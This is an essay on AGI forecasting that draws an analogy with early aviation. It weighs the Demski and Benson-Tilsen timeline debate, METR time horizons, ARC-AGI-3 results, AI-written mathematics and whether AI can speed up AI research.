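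Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the brain never has enough of these, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

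A small example shows what each side has right. Suppose a rule gives a yes or no answer for every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 combinations, so the number of possible rules is 2^1024, or about 10^308. Nobody could learn them all, but a person could learn any one of them by writing its 1,024 answers on a few sheets of paper. This is the kind of generality Hassabis has in mind. With 100 questions, the list would need about 10^30 answers, so a person could learn only rules with a pattern that allows a shorter description.

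Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a truly general AI is impossible, because a system that divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. If all sequences of heads and tails are equally likely, for example, no way of guessing the next toss is right more than half the time. But the tasks people care about are a small and far from random selection, and they overlap. If ten tasks each take 10 units of training when learned separately, they take 100 in total. If 7 of those units are the same for every task, a system that learns them together needs only 37:

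7 + 10 × 3 = 37

The argument therefore rules out a machine that excels at everything computable, but not one that does most human intellectual work. Goldfeder and colleagues would still object to calling the second machine general. They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any important task people do and could also take on useful tasks that people cannot. They would judge it by how quickly it learns something new.

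By that test, people and aeroplanes still differ greatly, even if both are specialised. A person who has trouble with a task can practise, whereas the Wrights had to rebuild the tail of their 1902 glider when it kept sliding sideways in turns.

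## Whether present AI systems are a proof of concept

In the early 2010s, some readers of an online forum compared AI with early aviation while discussing an interview by the mathematical physicist John Baez. One wrote that people had understood the basics of flight before they could fly, and that AI researchers were in the same position because they had a general theory of intelligence. For this reader, the equivalent of lift was induction, or predicting new cases from old ones. Another objected that the ancient Chinese had paper planes that flew but no correct theory of the air, whereas AI researchers had a theory but no "paper brain" that could think. Someone answered that AI did have its paper planes, namely forecasting programs and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists), and that these only had to handle harder tasks.

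AI researchers have since moved closer to the position of the Chinese. They have programs that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. Scaling laws predict a new program's error, but no theory predicts what it will be able to do. If these programs are working models of general intelligence, a forecaster can reasonably expect better ones to follow. If they are not, general intelligence still requires an invention.

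### What the early flying machines proved

A proof of concept is a working device, however poor, whose builders have overcome the essential difficulty. Aviation had several candidates before the Flyer:

| Machine | What it showed | What was missing | Years until the Flyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley's glider, 1853 | A fixed wing could carry a person | Engine, control | 50 |
| Alphonse Pénaud's rubber-powered model, 1871 | A small machine could fly under power and stay level by itself | Full-sized engine, control by a pilot | 32 |
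| Lilienthal's gliders, from 1891 | A person could glide repeatedly | Engine, adequate control | 12 |
| Langley's steam-powered model, 1896 | A larger machine could fly more than half a mile | A structure and controls fit for a pilot | 7 |
| The Wrights' glider, 1902 | A pilot could control a machine in three axes | Engine, propellers | 1 |

After any of these flights, a forecaster would have been right to expect improvement, but how long a piloted, powered aeroplane would take depended on what was still missing. After their 1902 glider, the Wrights still needed an engine, which they could build in about two months. Cayley needed one that nobody could have built in 1853. Tsvi asks for a proof of concept of the "core elements" before anyone forecasts AGI within a few years. If control was a core element of flight, Cayley's glider fails this test and the 1902 glider nearly passes.

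### Demski's first aeroplanes

In their 2025 debate, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen disagreed about what kind of machine AI developers had. In the more optimistic of Demski's two scenarios, present systems are "much like the first airplanes". People had always assumed that a computer able to converse like a person would also have a person's other abilities. Demski thought they may have been wrong only in expecting all those abilities to arrive at once. Benson-Tilsen thought language models had turned out to need less general intelligence for fluent conversation than people had expected, so fluency was weaker evidence of general intelligence than it would once have seemed.

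Demski put the writing of GPT-1 (2018) at the level of primary-school pupils and the work of GPT-4 (2023) at the level of undergraduates. He expected this trend to continue until models surpassed the best humans. Tsvi objected that the models learn from human writing, so progress could stop somewhere within the human range. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

Demski then relied on developers' ability to change their methods. A model that only imitates text can do no better than the people who wrote it. For ChatGPT, released in 2022, OpenAI added training on people's ratings of answers, which raises the limit to whatever people can recognise as good. The "reasoning models" of 2024 are also trained on problems whose answers a computer can check, so they can improve wherever such checks exist, even beyond human performance. Developers had made a change of this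 size about once every two years. Demski reckoned that superintelligence would arrive by 2030 only if one or two more such changes produced an AI capable of major innovation, or if larger training runs were enough by themselves before the money for them ran short around 2028.

During the debate, Demski gave three probabilities for superintelligence by about 2030: 60%, 50% and finally 30%. If the chance were the same each year for five years, 60% would mean about 17% a year, 30% about 7%, and Tsvi's figure of less than 4% would mean under 1%. Demski thought the chance would be no more than 10% if training runs grew about 570-fold by July 2030 and nothing else changed, so most of his 30% depended on new methods. He admitted that his forecasts depended on whom he had last talked to. He expected superintelligence to take decades after talking to Tsvi, and less than ten years after talking to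 Kokotajlo.

Tsvi's main doubt was about creativity. In his view, a child works out the idea of a chair alone and later learns the word for it, whereas a language model takes its ideas from text. The text also omits most of what a model would need in order to learn how people find ideas, because mathematicians publish their proofs but not their false starts.

Demski thought models were already slightly creative. He cited an experiment in which a model that had seen only a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write out the function. For example, inputs of 1, 2 and 3 might give 4, 7 and 10, and the model would have to find 3x + 1. Tsvi answered that the model was attaching a name to ideas it already had. That is true of this example, which needs only multiplication and addition. But most human discoveries also combine older ideas. Demski worried that people would keep redefining creativity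 as whatever AI could not yet do.

### Steel, horses and dams

Tsvi argued that a computer does not become intelligent by chance, just as a heap of steel does not become a bridge by chance. Demski replied that bridges become much more likely when people are trying to build them, and asked whether the same argument would have shown that bridges were a long way off. A reader answered that bridges were a long way off for most of the time before they existed.

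Demski later offered his own heap analogy, in which developers might throw so much steel into the river that the pile rose above the water and someone could drive across it, with no guarantee of safety. Tsvi said it would collapse under the first truck. The exchange fairly illustrates the dispute over scaling, because a heap works only if crossing the river requires little more than height.

Tsvi's other comparison was with horse-drawn carriages. Suppose the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight. Someone who extends the trend will conclude that horses will soon pull a skyscraper on a trailer. Vehicles did become that powerful, or nearly, but only after engineers had replaced horses with several other technologies. Demski accepted most of this but doubted that the choice of technology mattered so much in AI, where he thought rival methods did about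 equally well given similar effort and computing power.

The carriage example weakens the case for short timelines less than it seems to. Someone forecasting when AGI will arrive does not care which method produces it, and in the example power kept rising as methods changed. Tsvi also has to show that replacement methods will arrive slowly. He argues from the history of science that most researchers never have the kind of idea needed, but Demski did not share that judgement.

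Demski compared AI's abilities to water behind a dam that had risen from an inch to several feet. Tsvi replied that the recent rise came from a second dam upstream, which someone had just opened completely. He meant the stock of human writing, which could produce such a rise only once. Demski thought this water might burst the next dam, because even a model with no ideas of its own could combine published ideas about AI and turn them into working programs. Projects that had taken generations of graduate students 30 years might then take weeks.

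### Brooks's Moon and Hales's simulator

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks compares the work of AI researchers from 1956 onwards to flight in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the light engine that made powered flight possible. He compares human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which requires a rocket. On this analogy, present AI systems are a proof of concept for better systems of the same kind, but not for human-level intelligence.

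Brooks adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is, meaning how hard the planet's gravity makes it to leave. The rocket equation shows how much this matters:

starting mass / final mass = e^(v/w)

Here v is the speed the rocket has to reach and w is the speed of its exhaust. A low orbit around the Earth takes about 7.9 kilometres per second, and 3.5 is a reasonable exhaust speed for a chemical rocket. Ignoring air resistance and other losses, the rocket must start out with this many times its final mass:

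e^(7.9/3.5) ≈ 9.6

On a planet of the same density but twice the diameter, surface gravity and the speed needed for orbit both double. The ratio of a rocket's launch mass to its mass on reaching orbit rises to about 91. At four times the diameter it is about 8,300, which is why Brooks says chemical rockets might never be enough.

Brooks argues that human-level AI could be far harder than anyone expects. The same uncertainty means it could be easier, since on a planet half as wide as the Earth the ratio is only 3.1. He nonetheless predicts that human-level AI will stay out of reach for "a long, long time", which does not follow from not knowing how hard it is. He acknowledges that he held this belief first and looked for an analogy afterwards. One of his readers pointed out that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas researchers can build many useful partial minds between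 present AI and human-level AI, and may learn something from each.

In The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston*, the engineer and neuroscientist Colin Hales denies that computer scientists have built even the equivalent of a poor aeroplane. He agrees with step 3. People cooked with fire before they had a theory of combustion, and the Wrights flew before anyone had worked out the detailed physics, so he wants to build a thinking machine first and study it afterwards. But Hales thinks AI programmers who compute a model of thought and expect thought are like a pilot who flies from Melbourne to London in a simulator and expects to get out in London. He would instead make artificial brain tissue from inorganic materials to reproduce the electrical signals and electromagnetic fields of real brains.

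A simulated flight does not achieve the purpose of flight, which is to move a body. Intellectual work is different, since a simulated addition still gives the right sum and a proof is valid whatever produced it. Hales's argument may bear on whether a machine has experiences, but to apply it to AGI, he would have to show that a brain's electromagnetic fields do useful work that a computer cannot calculate. He calls an AGI "a modeller of the unknown", in contrast to programs that play chess or win quiz shows. That description suggests a test that a computer program could pass or fail.

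### Longer tasks and unfamiliar games

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered recent figures by up to 20%. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

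Time horizons have grown fast enough to surprise even people who expected growth. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a mid-January forecast for the year that looked clearly too conservative by early March.

A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that a model can replace someone for two working days. Suppose, for illustration, that its chance of finishing a task that takes a person t hours is:

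1 / (1 + t/16)

It then succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks. For an 80% chance of success, the task must take no more than 4 hours. The limit is about 1.8 hours for a 90% chance and about ten minutes for a 99% chance.

The gap between what models can do half the time and what they can do reliably could become much wider. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 models will have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that would take a person years or decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast task length is closer to hours or days.

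These conditions exclude much ordinary work. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), lists the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it are still odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines and a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

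ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to Hales's "unknown". It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the game). That harness used features OpenAI designed to manage what information from earlier in the game stays available to the model. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, so its score is the one that allows a fair comparison.

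If ordinary software can supply a memory that the model lacks, the missing ability was less fundamental than it looked, just as the Wrights fixed their glider's sideways slide with a movable tail. This supports Demski's expectation that developers would fix such faults one at a time. But software that manages a game's history well may not help a model manage a café. The Foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI.

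### AI-written mathematics

In 2025, Demski found that language models explained textbook mathematics well but made basic mistakes when he asked about something slightly new. Their proofs of new theorems usually had a step that assumed what they were meant to prove, and newer models made the same mistake in ways that were harder to spot.

This was no longer a fair description by the following spring. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had spent several weeks on an open problem when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. Knuth called this a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge that gave entrants a week to have AI models attempt ten research-level questions. In October, a month after its Navier-Stokes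 claim, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

Mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. The developer gets feedback as clear as the Wrights had when a machine left the ground, without the physical danger. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies see combining machine learning's insights with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. They are hoping the approach will extend to other subjects, but few of those have anything like a proof checker.

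Mathematicians also want to understand things, which takes more than a list of true theorems. In *LLMs in math 2026*, Pixton (2026) writes that language models became a net benefit to his mathematical understanding that year, but the effect was still relatively small. The most straightforward help was with programming, when he wanted to compute an example too messy to do by hand.

### Can AI agents do research?

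In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. A second model gave similar results on one of the papers. This pattern of successful programming and failed research matches what Tsvi would expect, though two cases are very few and authors may be hard to please about their own questions.

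AI companies report large gains from their own systems. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, although it used its own models for these ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

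A share of the work is not the same as a gain in speed. Tsvi once explained this with a program that spends half its time on one operation and a quarter on each of two others. Cutting the first operation from 50% of the original time to 1% makes the whole program almost twice as fast:

1 / (0.01 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 1.96

Cutting it further, to 0.1%, raises this only to 2.00, because the other two operations now take nearly all the time.

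Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an existing system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, a computer tests each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. One of the debate's readers pointed out that it had made some basic routines in Gemini's training 23% faster on average. Total training time fell by 1%, which implies those routines had taken up only about a twentieth of it.

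If the 26% of research that Claude leads had once taken 26% of the time, and now took none, Anthropic's research would go at most 1.35 times as fast:

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

The company could gain more by running many experiments that people never had time for. Tsvi thought research was unlikely to go more than twice as fast. Even with these experiments, it would exceed that speed only if AI took over well over half of the work or greatly improved the rest.

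### What would change their minds

Tsvi named three things he thought language models probably would not do within the next few years:

- come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own;
- do insightful science without help;
- perform as well as the models of the time after training on 300 times less data.

He later thought the last figure should have been 1,000 or 3,000. He meant ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by the age of 40. Someone who reads a book a week from the age of 10 to 40 reads about 1,560 books, or roughly 200 million tokens at 130,000 tokens per book. Ten times that is 2 billion tokens. Kimi K2's developers trained it on 15.5 trillion, over 7,000 times as many.

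Demski had been encouraged by the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train models on about as much text as a child encounters. Some of these models had matched GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Tsvi replied that GPT-2's performance was much worse than that of current models. Demski thought a better-funded attempt might match GPT-4, which would come close to meeting the test. The successes of 2026 are not relevant to the test, because the models behind them learned from far more text than anyone could read.

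The test about concepts is harder to apply. Tsvi noted that a short script could print definitions of the form "a space in which every set with property P also has property Q". With 100 properties, it would produce 9,900 definitions, and a few might be new and useful. He would be impressed if a model had been the first to think of something like curvature. He also described a cleaner but very expensive experiment, in which researchers would remove every mention of angular momentum from the training text and then test whether the model can learn the idea from a few examples and reason with it.

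Early in 2026 a reader asked him whether AI solutions to two open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed his mind. "Very little", he answered, adding that the solutions were hard to evaluate. He said that proving something new doesn't always involve inventing a concept, and that he would be alarmed if mathematicians began taking concepts from AI models and building theories on them. This is consistent with what he had said beforehand. But some later AI proofs come closer to what would alarm him. One took a largely different direction from earlier work on its problem, and a commentator expected parts of it to inspire further proofs.

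Cole Wyeth, another reader, thought Tsvi had overlooked a better objection, that the models were bad at acting on plans. Claude had run a vending-machine business terribly, and no model had finished a Pokémon game with a fixed set of aids. Wyeth said competent performance at such tasks would raise his probability of short timelines to at least 75%, and that he would change his mind if models could do realistic software tasks that take 8 to 16 hours. METR's estimates entered that range in February 2026, although its tasks are tidier than most real ones. Wyeth had already written in December 2025 that he increasingly trusted the trend and might lose a bet with Kokotajlo, but he still thought the steady growth fitted his view that acting on plans is hard.

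Demski said he would move significantly towards longer timelines if language models still played games below a child's level at the end of 2025. He excluded Pokémon, because developers had begun to adapt their systems to it. The ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026 suggest that models did still play unfamiliar games very badly at the end of 2025. By his rule, this counted against a short timeline, but by September scores on the same test counted in favour of one.

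Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has also kept revising its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again.

Longer time horizons can do little to settle the argument between Demski and Tsvi, because Tsvi allowed for them. He wrote in 2025 that he would not be very surprised if AI soon drove cars or managed vending machines. Suppose the growth in time horizons in 2026 was 1.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it is not. Tsvi's probability of AGI by 2030 would then rise from 4% to about 6%, and Demski's from 30% to 39%. A stream of new concepts from AI that mathematicians adopted might be ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030, which would instead raise their probabilities to 29% and 81%.

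Present AI systems are well past the stage of Cayley's glider in software and in mathematics that a computer can check. They have not yet shown, to the satisfaction of the people who asked for a demonstration, that they can form new concepts and judge which research is worth doing. Demski's forecast does not strictly need such a demonstration, since AI could speed up human researchers without these abilities. The most important measurement for his case is how much faster AI research as a whole is going.
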